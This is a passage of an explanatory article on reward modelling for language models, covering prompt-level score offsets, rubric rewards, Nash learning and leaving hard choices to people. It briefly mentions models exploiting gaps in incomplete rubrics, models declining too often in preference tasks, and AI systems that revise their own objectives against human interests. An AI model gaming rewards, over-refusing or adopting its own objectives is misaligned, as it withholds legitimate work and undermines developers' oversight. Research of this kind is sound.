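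On HelpSteer, the correlation between the average score of a prompt's responses and their average human rating ranged from 0.40 to 0.58 across the six models. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction and scored the responses again, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. So the scores reflected which prompts had better responses largely because the models scored each response together with its prompt.

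Some of the variation between prompts seems to have little to do with quality, though. On HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for an estimated 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores, but about 0% of the variation in human ratings. People's ratings of two responses to the same prompt were no more alike than their ratings of responses to different prompts. On the original HelpSteer, prompt differences accounted for 45% to 65% of the variation for a wider group of 18 models and 26% for people. Prompt length may explain part of this gap between models and people. On HelpSteer2, all 17 models in one check gave lower average scores to responses to longer prompts, while human ratings showed no clear difference.

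The offsets can therefore contain both useful information and bias, and the bias is hard to correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that the same reward score may correspond to different quality for a coding question and a creative-writing prompt, so a single conversion from scores to quality can't be right for both. In the HelpSteer experiments, several formulas that combined a response's score with its prompt's average did not clearly improve on the raw scores. Fixed cut-offs also transferred badly between datasets. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30% of responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2.

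#### Training on prompt averages

A more direct remedy is to train the reward model to predict the average quality of the responses to each prompt. Suppose people rate four responses to a prompt 4, 3, 3 and 2, and a model predicts 3, 2, 2 and 1. The model gets every difference right, but its average is one point too low. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the training penalty into one part for errors in the differences between responses to the same prompt and another for the error in their average. They then trained small models with the correct averages, with averages shuffled between prompts, and with no penalty for the average.

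They trained on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each, and tested on 1,123 others. For the larger of two model sizes, the results were as follows:

| Training | Average rating of the top 30% | Same-prompt pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Correct averages | 3.35 | 75.3% |
| Shuffled averages | 3.23 | 74.7% |
| No averages | 3.23 | 76.1% |

Training with correct averages gave an unrounded advantage of 0.118 points over training without averages. A random selection would average 2.85, so learning the averages increased the gain over random selection by nearly a third. The model trained without averages was slightly better at ordering responses to the same prompt, so a benchmark that tests only same-prompt pairs would have scored it higher, even though it was worse at selecting from the pool. The smaller model showed the same pattern, and the advantage appeared in all five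 repetitions at both sizes.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on pairs from HelpSteer2. The model trained on the correct averages beat the one trained with Bradley-Terry by 0.18 points when selecting from HelpSteer. In this experiment, however, it also ordered slightly more same-prompt pairs correctly, so the gain may not come only from better offsets.

These experiments have several limits. The trained models had under two billion parameters, which is small by current standards. How much subtracting averages hurt the results depended on which models had written the extra responses. The researchers also trained language models on data filtered with and without the subtraction and detected no difference between the resulting models, so the experiments do not establish that selecting higher-rated responses produces a better model.

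A more basic limit is that the test relies on human ratings to measure success and treats a 3 for one prompt as equal to a 3 for another. Only one person rated each HelpSteer response, and a lenient rater may give a 3 where a strict rater would give a 2. The results show that reward scores partly predict where people place responses on a shared scale, but the raters had to use that scale whether or not it made sense across prompts.

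### Agreement between prompts and within them

Information about prompts can also make a judge look better than it is. Suppose a judge gives every response to an easy prompt 90 out of 100 and every response to a hard one 40. Its scores might correlate well with people's ratings, but it would be useless for choosing between two responses to the same prompt.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared GPT-5's scores with reference scores released with the data, using 5,000 prompts from Arena with four responses each. The correlation was 0.47 overall, but 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Choosing the response GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would give.

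Part of the problem was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two similar responses the same score about two thirds of the time. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking it to compare the two responses directly raised the share of the possible improvement it achieved from 21% to 61%, though the set included 500 easy pairs in which one response was deliberately unhelpful. Recalibrating five judges' scores to match the reference scores more closely raised their overall correlations by about 23% but hardly improved selection, because the adjustment did not change which response scored higher.

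All five judges agreed with the reference scores more closely overall than within prompts. For GPT-5.2, the correlation was 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, and for Llama 3.3 70B it was 0.31 overall and 0.23 within prompts. The within-prompt correlation matters to a developer choosing among responses to one prompt, while a developer filtering a mixed data set also benefits from agreement on differences between prompts, as the HelpSteer results show.

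Landesberg also found that differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores. The near-zero figure for human ratings in HelpSteer2 was calculated differently, but the gap is still large. How much quality appears to vary between prompts may depend heavily on who assigns the ratings, which responses they see and what instructions they follow.

#### Learning from users' reactions

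One way to compare responses to different prompts on a common scale is to measure how satisfied people are with the responses to their own prompts. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats between people and language models. They used another model to classify each user's next message as rejecting the response, correcting an error, engaging with the response or expressing satisfaction. In a preliminary sample, about 82% of messages gave no clear feedback and only 1% were positive, so they looked for indirect signs of approval and left out the unclear cases. This produced about 186,000 labelled responses.

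The reward model learned to predict these four levels, which are ranked from worse to better across all prompts. Peng and colleagues tested it on 948 new cases, measuring how often it scored a response with positive feedback above one with negative feedback, regardless of their prompts. It did better than several reward models trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

The test somewhat favours *WildReward*, because the test labels came from much the same procedure as its training labels. The test also can't separate the quality of a response from the nature of its prompt. A model that ignored the responses could still do fairly well by recognising which requests usually leave people satisfied. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried the larger *WildReward* model on HelpSteer, it selected responses with an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the other six models.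 So although it was better at predicting satisfaction in WildChat, it had no clear advantage in selecting responses that HelpSteer's raters found helpful.

Satisfaction can also conflict with other standards. For example, users often react badly when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues therefore corrected 572 labels, a tiny share of their data. The smaller version of their model rated the proper refusal higher in 90.4% of test cases with the correction and 28.5% without it.

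### Asking labellers to compare across prompts

Labellers could supply the missing information by comparing responses to different prompts. In the four-response example, one reliable win rate between a sonnet and a fix would determine the offset between the two prompts. If labellers chose Fix A over Sonnet A 73% of the time, Fix A's score would have to be one point higher. With more prompts, such comparisons would have to connect them all, either directly or through other prompts.

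Sun and colleagues give another reason to collect these comparisons. They assume that labellers make fewer mistakes when two responses differ more in quality. Two responses by one model to the same prompt are often about equally good, but responses to different prompts tend to differ more because some prompts get better responses on average. In one version of their model, labellers mark 67% of same-prompt pairs correctly, and doubling the spread of quality raises this to 78%. They prove that, under fairly general assumptions, labels are at least as accurate on average for pairs from different prompts as for pairs from the same prompt.

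In one set of experiments, reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons were generally better at picking the best of many responses to a prompt than models trained on the same number of same-prompt comparisons. The benefit was greatest when the two responses to each prompt were of similar quality. It largely disappeared when each same-prompt pair consisted of the best and worst of ten responses.

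In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) found a similar benefit when a program chose which pairs to label. They tested eight ways of choosing, and allowing cross-prompt pairs usually reduced the number of labels the reward model needed. The gain was largest when the program chose the pairs whose winner it could least predict.

In both studies, the labels again came from existing reward models instead of people. Those models already scored responses on a common scale, so no labeller had to decide how a sonnet might be better than a bug fix. But that scale could have contained arbitrary offsets between prompts. Since the tests only selected among responses to the same prompt, they couldn't be used to tell whether the new models had learned sensible offsets or copied arbitrary ones.

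Human comparisons, like those Bansal and colleagues collected, could test whether a common scale exists. Suppose labellers prefer a bug fix to a sonnet 73% of the time, and the sonnet to a recipe equally often. Bradley-Terry scores then predict that the fix will beat the recipe 88% of the time. If it won only half of those comparisons, no choice of offsets could make the scores fit all three results. Even if the prediction held, the offsets would apply only to the question labellers answered. Asking which response left its user more satisfied, or which would be more useful for training a particular model, could give different offsets and change which responses a developer keeps.

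## Methods that do without a single scale

Developers who doubt that one number can describe a response can instead keep a score for each attribute, a score for each group of readers, a win rate for each pair of responses, or a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. They still need a rule for choosing between responses, because the user usually receives only one and training has to make some responses more likely than others. The most common rules reduce these records to one number for each response.

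### Separate scores and rubrics

In the short-story example, the blunt response scores 9 for completeness and 3 for encouragement, and the gentle one scores 5 and 8. To choose between them, a developer usually multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results, which puts every response back on a single scale. The weights can depend on the prompt, so that encouragement counts for more when a beginner asks about a first story than when a lawyer asks about a contract. Each prompt then has its own scale, but the totals still rank all the responses to that prompt.

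Rubrics let the criteria depend on the prompt too. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several language models propose criteria for a prompt, and a second step merges them into one checklist. Each criterion has a description, a weight and a label marking it as essential or additional. A program checks criteria with a definite answer, such as a specific time, and a model judge handles the rest. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the judge answers "yes", "part" or "no" for each criterion, and the training program takes a weighted sum of the answers. *EvoRS* (2026) observes that newer methods adapt the criteria but generally don't change how the criteria are converted into a reward.

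Adding up points hides differences between responses. If warmth earns three points, brevity two and rhyme one, a warm poem scores the same as a brief, rhymed one. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from exam design. The method treats the pattern of verdicts on the criteria as evidence about one underlying quality, and gives more weight to criteria that separate strong responses from weak ones. When used to train a small model, it raised the average criterion score by 1.7 points over a standard method, and by 2.8 to 5.6 points on the harder medical and science criteria. But it assumes that all the criteria measure the same quality, so it depends on a single scale even more than adding up points does.

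Training on rubrics has other weaknesses. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training a small model on prompts with about seven criteria each. The average score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over three passes through the data, then declined. Scores improved most on criteria for style, phrasing and format, while the model still failed some criteria for content and facts. *RARE* (2026) warns that fixed criteria can stop distinguishing between responses as a model improves, and that a model can exploit whatever an incomplete list leaves out. It replaces only the criteria that no longer separate responses.

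A developer can avoid weights by putting the attributes in order of priority. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares answers to legal questions first on whether they rightly attempt an answer, then on whether the supplied documents support them, then on correctness, and last on completeness. The first difference decides the comparison. If the documents don't contain the answer, only declining to answer counts. This rule still gives a complete ranking, as a dictionary orders words by their first differing letter, and numbers can represent that ranking. Strict priority makes sense when an unsupported legal claim could do serious harm. It would work badly for retirement poems, because if humour came first, the slightest difference in humour would outweigh any difference in warmth.

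The alternative is to keep the scores separate. One response dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Adding page numbers raises the blunt response's completeness from 9 to 9.3, so the new version dominates the old one. Neither version dominates the gentle response or is dominated by it. No single set of scores can represent this pattern, which is the one in the small-improvement argument.

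However, dominance settles few comparisons when there are many attributes. If attributes were independent and never tied, one of two responses would dominate the other 50% of the time with two attributes, but only 3% of the time with six. Wang describes a study in which researchers simulated hundreds of possible rules for allocating donor livers, removed the dominated ones and left policymakers to choose among the rest. But Wang points out that some undominated options may be equally good, so listing them doesn't identify the hard choices.

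### Scores for different readers

Other methods keep a spread of scores for each response. Suppose 60% of readers would give the comic retirement poem 9 out of 10 and the other 40% would give it 2, while everyone would give the quiet poem 6. The comic poem has the higher average, 6.2, but the quiet poem has the higher score from its least satisfied readers. A developer can choose by the average or by the score from the least satisfied group, and either rule gives each poem a single number. If the developer knows which group a user belongs to, the model can use that group's scores instead, so that each group has its own scale.

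*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes models that learn separate scoring rules for individuals or groups. Some use ideal points, an idea from political science in which each person has a preferred position and likes options close to it. One reader's ideal poem might be short and very funny, and another's long and sentimental. The paper also cites work on when maximising the average score across groups gives the best single model for everyone. Finding that model may require knowing each labeller's group, which preference data often lack.

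Models can learn something about where readers disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) tested a model that predicts a distribution of scores, using pairs from HelpSteer2 that several labellers had judged. The model's predictions matched the spread of human judgments better than single scores or one distribution applied to every pair. The predicted distributions had several peaks more often when labellers were sharply divided. *MixDPO* (2026) lets the strength of preference vary across training examples, and it learns a wider variation from data with conflicting judgments. Such predictions could help a developer decide when to ask users what they want, but they don't determine which response to return.

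Comparisons may also fail to determine how widely scores are spread. If scores follow normal curves, a response that leads by 1 point on average wins 84% of comparisons when the standard deviation of the lead is 1 point, and so does a response that leads by 3 points when the standard deviation is 3 points. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* addresses this problem by adding coarse labels of each response's quality, which tie the scores to fixed points. It also cites an earlier model of this kind that performed about as well as Bradley-Terry.

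A distribution of scores represents disagreement among readers better than it represents one reader who can't rank two responses. A reader who finds the blunt and gentle feedback on a par doesn't hold two opposing preferences, and may be sure how good each response is.

### Pairwise models and Nash learning

A pairwise preference model takes two responses together and estimates the chance that the first would be preferred. Since it doesn't score each response separately, it can represent a cycle, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. It takes more computation than scoring, because comparing every pair of sixteen poems requires 120 runs instead of 16. Its answer may also depend on which poem comes first. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos and colleagues compared such a model with a reward model of the same size on text summaries. The pairwise model predicted about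 78% of preferences correctly at its best, against 76% for the reward model.

Munos and colleagues choose responses without scores by treating the choice as a game between two players. Each player writes a response to the same prompt and tries to maximise the chance of beating the other. The players may choose their responses at random, with any probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Because the rules are the same for both players, an equilibrium strategy wins at least half the time on average against any opponent, counting a tie as half a win.

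Take the three poems from the Condorcet cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. The table gives the win rate of each strategy on the left against each poem:

| Strategy | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Always B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Always C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Each poem a third of the time | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

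A player who always writes A loses two thirds of the time to an opponent who always writes C. Writing A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each is better, but C still beats this mixture 54% of the time. Only an equal mixture of the three gives an opponent no advantage. Against A, for example, its win rate is the average of 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3, which is 1/2.

The mixture is unequal when the majorities differ in size. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time, a player using the equilibrium strategy chooses C two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth of the time each. A's lead over B doesn't give it a larger share, because a player who chose A more often would lose more often to C.

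#### When the solution is a mixture

Liu and colleagues prove that, if no two responses tie, the solution is a mixture if and only if no response beats all the others by a majority. If one response beats all the others, both players always return it, even when the remaining responses form a cycle. The proof does not include the penalty that developers usually add for moving the model far from its original behaviour. A mixture must contain at least three responses, but it need not contain every response in a cycle. In one of their examples, four responses form a cycle and the solution leaves one of them out.

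The mixture comes from cycles, not from the presence of a minority, although Liu and colleagues see it as a way to preserve minority preferences. If 51% of readers prefer one poem and 49% prefer another, the solution always returns the first. In the earlier example with 100 readers, Nash learning always returns A, although 45 readers like it least. Bradley-Terry training ranks B first. Liu and colleagues give a five-labeller example with the same structure and regard the majority winner as the better choice.

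Even when the solution is a mixture, it doesn't match poems to readers. The equal mixture in the three-poem cycle gives each reader a poem at random, and two thirds of readers would have preferred a particular one of the other two.

The game handles the small-improvement pattern well. In the earlier case, labellers clearly prefer the improved blunt response to the original, but split evenly between the gentle response and either blunt one. Always returning the improved blunt response, always returning the gentle one, and any mixture of the two are all equilibrium strategies. A strategy that ever returns the original blunt response is not an equilibrium, because the improved version would beat that strategy more than half the time. The game therefore rules out the response that is clearly worse than another, but doesn't rank the gentle response against the improved blunt one. The result is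 the same whether labellers split evenly because they find the responses unrankable or because they hold firm, opposing views.

#### How training brings back a score

There are far too many possible responses for a training program to solve the game directly, so it scores each response by its win rate against the model's current responses. Suppose the model now writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% of the time each. C's score is 62%, A's is 50% and B's is 38%, so training makes C more likely. Once the model mostly writes C, B has the highest score.

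Each step therefore has a single scale, but the ranking changes as the model changes. Training can keep moving round the cycle, and for the basic method the mathematical guarantee applies to a mixture of all the successive versions, whereas developers normally keep only one. Munos and colleagues proved that the final version also converges when the game includes a penalty for moving away from the original model.

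*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical survey, reports that one form of Nash learning beat a model trained with an ordinary reward model in 59.8% of comparisons on a summarisation task. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the advantage came from representing cycles.

A method designed to avoid a single scale can still rely entirely on one in practice. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) tested the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. For each prompt, the model being trained wrote five responses and GPT-4o wrote a sixth. GPT-4o then scored all six from 0 to 6 using six criteria. The researchers kept pairs whose scores differed enough and trained the model to favour the higher-scoring response in each. Because each response had a single score, these pairs couldn't contain a cycle.

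Three rounds of this training raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%, after a correction for length. Mistral 7B's rose from 6.8% to 18.4%. GPT-4o was the teacher, the opponent and the judge, so the judge may have favoured models trained to resemble it. The researchers also ran each configuration only once. In separate tests, Llama's win rate fell by 6 to 10 points after changes such as removing GPT-4o's own responses or the pairs carried over from earlier rounds. Much of the gain therefore seems to depend on features unrelated to cycles.

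In another variant, described in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), the players move in turn. The leader writes a response, and the follower learns to write one that people would prefer to it. If the leader writes A, the follower can answer with C and win two thirds of the time. This suits a user who has read one poem and wants a better one. But when preferences form a cycle, a user who keeps asking for improvements could go from A to C, then to B, and back to A, without reaching a final answer.

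### The general preference model

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proposes a cheaper way to represent cycles. Its general preference model reads each response once, as a reward model does, but returns a short embedding instead of a single score. In the simplest case the embedding has two numbers, (a₁, a₂) for response A and (b₁, b₂) for response B. The model combines them as follows:

s(A over B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

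The chance that A beats B is then 1/(1 + exp(−s)). Swapping A and B only reverses the sign of s, so the order of the responses doesn't affect the prediction. If the second number is 1 for every response, s is a₁ − b₁, and the model is the same as Bradley-Terry.

Cycles become possible when both numbers vary. Suppose the three poems have these embeddings, which are evenly spaced around a circle:

| Poem | First number | Second number |
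|---|---|---|
| A | −0.87 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

For A over B, s is (−0.87 × −0.5) − (−0.5 × 0.87), or 0.87. The result is the same for B over C and for C over A, so each poem beats the next 70% of the time.

A longer embedding consists of several such pairs of numbers. The model calculates a result for each pair, weights the results according to the prompt, and adds them up. With enough pairs, it can represent any pattern of win rates among a finite set of responses, as long as no rate is exactly 0% or 100%. It can also represent the small-improvement pattern. If the two blunt responses have non-zero numbers only in the first pair and the gentle one only in the second, the gentle response wins half of its comparisons with each blunt one, while one blunt response can still beat the other.

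#### Results on cycles and on ordinary comparisons

The researchers tested the model on four small sets of cycles, each with 216 to 363 examples. It predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. Any ranking of three responses that form a cycle gets at least one of the three comparisons wrong, so no reward model could have exceeded 67% on complete cycles of three.

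But these are the cycles mentioned earlier, which the researchers constructed by switching between ratings of separate attributes. They also trained and tested the models on comparisons from the same data sets. The result shows that the general preference model can learn cycles when they exist, but it does not show that people's preferences contain them.

RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, gives evidence from more ordinary comparisons:

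| Base model | Bradley-Terry | General preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 74.9 | 82.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 90.6 | 91.9 |

These gains may not come from modeling cycles. RewardBench tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses, and a single pair can't form a cycle. The longer embedding may instead make the model easier to train or let it use more features of the text. The general preference model's figures are also the best from four embedding lengths. With the shortest embedding, the averages were 80.3 and 91.4. The gain was much smaller for the larger base model. For both base models, it came mainly from the chat categories, and safety scores were slightly lower.

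To train a language model, the researchers compared each response with several from the current model and averaged the results. This again gives every response one number, as in Nash learning. After three rounds, language models trained this way won more comparisons than those trained with Bradley-Terry scores, but they also wrote longer responses. With a correction for length, the Bradley-Terry versions did better in all four matched settings. In one, their win rate was 42.2%, against 37.7% for the other version. The researchers suggest that the general preference model may reward fuller answers, which the length correction then penalises. Whether or not they are right, better performance on constructed cycles didn't clearly produce better responses.

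### Leaving some pairs unranked

A model could instead rank only some pairs of responses. Wang argues that AI systems that maximise a weighted total can't do this, and that uncertainty in their choices doesn't solve the problem. A model that assigns 50% to each option may lack information, or the options may be equally good.

Wang suggests using several reward functions with slightly different weights and acting only when they agree. For the short story, two functions could give completeness the weights that illustrated Broome's account of vagueness, 50% and 60%. Both functions score the blunt response with page numbers above the original blunt response. They disagree on whether either blunt version should rank above the gentle response, so the system would mark those choices as hard. A larger improvement could make them agree. If the blunt response also praised what works in the story, raising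 its encouragement score from 3 to 5, both functions would score it above the gentle response.

Where Broome would call the hard comparisons vague, Wang follows the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz in treating each set of weights as a permissible way to value the options. On this view, no single set is correct even with full information, so the aim is not to find one.

Somebody still has to decide which weights to allow. If the developer allowed only weights from 50% to 55%, every function would prefer the gentle response to the original blunt one, and the system wouldn't mark the choice as hard. The proposal replaces an exact ranking with an exact boundary between easy and hard choices, which may be just as difficult to justify. Wang presents it as conceptual and hasn't tested it. He expects it to be slower and more expensive than using one reward function.

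Language models can already describe a choice as hard and explain why. Wang thinks this is different from facing the choice, since a model recommending Lisbon or Barcelona for a holiday has no interest of its own in architecture or low prices. The distinction matters less to a developer who only needs to know when to stop and ask. For that, the model has to flag hard choices without flagging too many easy ones. Hosseini and colleagues found that some models chose the option to decline too often when they had to follow chains of stated preferences. They didn't see this mistake in their other preference tasks, and they suggest that the chains' complexity may explain it.

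### Returning the choice to a person

Chang's proposed design, the Parity Model, would have the system identify hard choices and return them to people. According to Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, she and her colleagues are developing mathematical and computational tools for this in a one-year project that uses simplified models. In recruitment, for instance, developers would program the criteria for a good candidate. When two candidates are on a par, the system would ask the hiring committee to clarify which values matter most. The committee's answer would decide the outcome and change how the system works in future.

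The committee's answer can therefore make a scale usable again. If the committee decides that originality matters more than experience for this job, the system may be able to rank later candidates who would otherwise have been on a par. The people responsible for the decision have then chosen the priority, rather than an engineer setting it in advance by adjusting weights until the results look acceptable.

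Chang wants people involved for more than the information they can supply. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a 2025 talk in which Chang distinguished committing to an option from drifting into it. Committing to an option gives a person a new reason to choose it. For example, a writer who commits to becoming a professional may gain a reason to want blunt feedback. Chang holds that a machine might predict this commitment but can't make it for the writer.

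In Cherwell's 2026 interview *Ruth Chang*, the interviewer suggested that forced rankings would cause trouble only in hard cases. Chang replied with an analogy to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career and home. Even if none of their choices is bad, a child who always follows them doesn't fully exercise their own agency. She thinks forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts value, and accepts that fixing the problem will be expensive.

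None of these public statements reports a test of the Parity Model, so its main support is still Chang's argument for parity. Wang agrees with Chang that some choices are hard but objects to how she applies the idea to AI. According to Wang, Chang doesn't specify which kinds of AI system she means, although a language model giving advice differs from a program steering a car. Chang also doesn't explain why AI systems must recognise hard choices when people have long accepted ordinary computer programs that can't. And she defines a hard choice in terms of reasons, while Wang thinks current AI systems don't respond to reasons at all.

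Wang's most practical objection to asking a person is that it sometimes defeats the purpose of the system. A self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would be useless and dangerous. Wang lists two other options. The system could pick at random, which is fast, takes little computation and seems acceptable for a choice between Lisbon and Barcelona. Or it could change its own objectives until it had a preference, somewhat as people do when they deliberate. Wang knows of no technology that does this as people do, and warns that a system able to revise its objectives might adopt ones that conflict with ours.

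### The cost of asking and the cost of a made-up ranking

For a retirement poem, asking can be as simple as showing the user two poems. If reading the second takes 20 seconds and replacing an unsuitable poem takes a minute, showing both saves time on average only when the chance that the user would reject the model's pick is more than one in three. The chance could easily be that high if the model doesn't know whether the retiree likes jokes. If the two poems are on a par for the user, either is acceptable and reading the second wastes 20 seconds.

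Chang could answer that this calculation leaves out the value of making the choice oneself. That value seems small for a poem and much larger for a career or a medical treatment. The case for asking the person is therefore strongest when the choice would shape their life, and such choices are usually rare and slow enough for them to take part.

Unnecessary questions could be a serious problem even with a fairly accurate system. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 choices are hard, and the system flags 95% of the hard ones and 10% of the others. It would ask the user about 143 of the choices on average, and two thirds of those questions would be unnecessary. Users who learn to ignore the questions would no longer make the choices the system was meant to leave to them.

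A made-up ranking may do little harm to any one user but have a large effect when a developer trains on it. Suppose the blunt and gentle responses are on a par, the model writes each half the time, and the reward model scores the gentle one 0.2 higher. In the ideal result of penalised reinforcement learning with a penalty strength β of 0.1, the gentle response becomes about 7.4 times as likely as the blunt one, so the model writes it 88% of the time. Each writer would still get acceptable feedback, but nearly all of them would get the gentle kind, even though neither kind is better.

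Developers can reduce this effect without asking anyone by leaving out pairs that the system marks as hard, so that those comparisons don't push the model towards either response. This loses some data, including real preferences that the system has wrongly marked as hard. Sending a million pairs to labellers instead would cost at least a million dollars, at Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per human comparison. The labellers also couldn't make a commitment on behalf of the person who will use the response.

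Once a model is in use, it can ask the user what they want before it writes anything. A writer who submits a short story often already knows whether they want every fault listed or enough encouragement to keep going, and can say in a few words what the model would otherwise have to guess.
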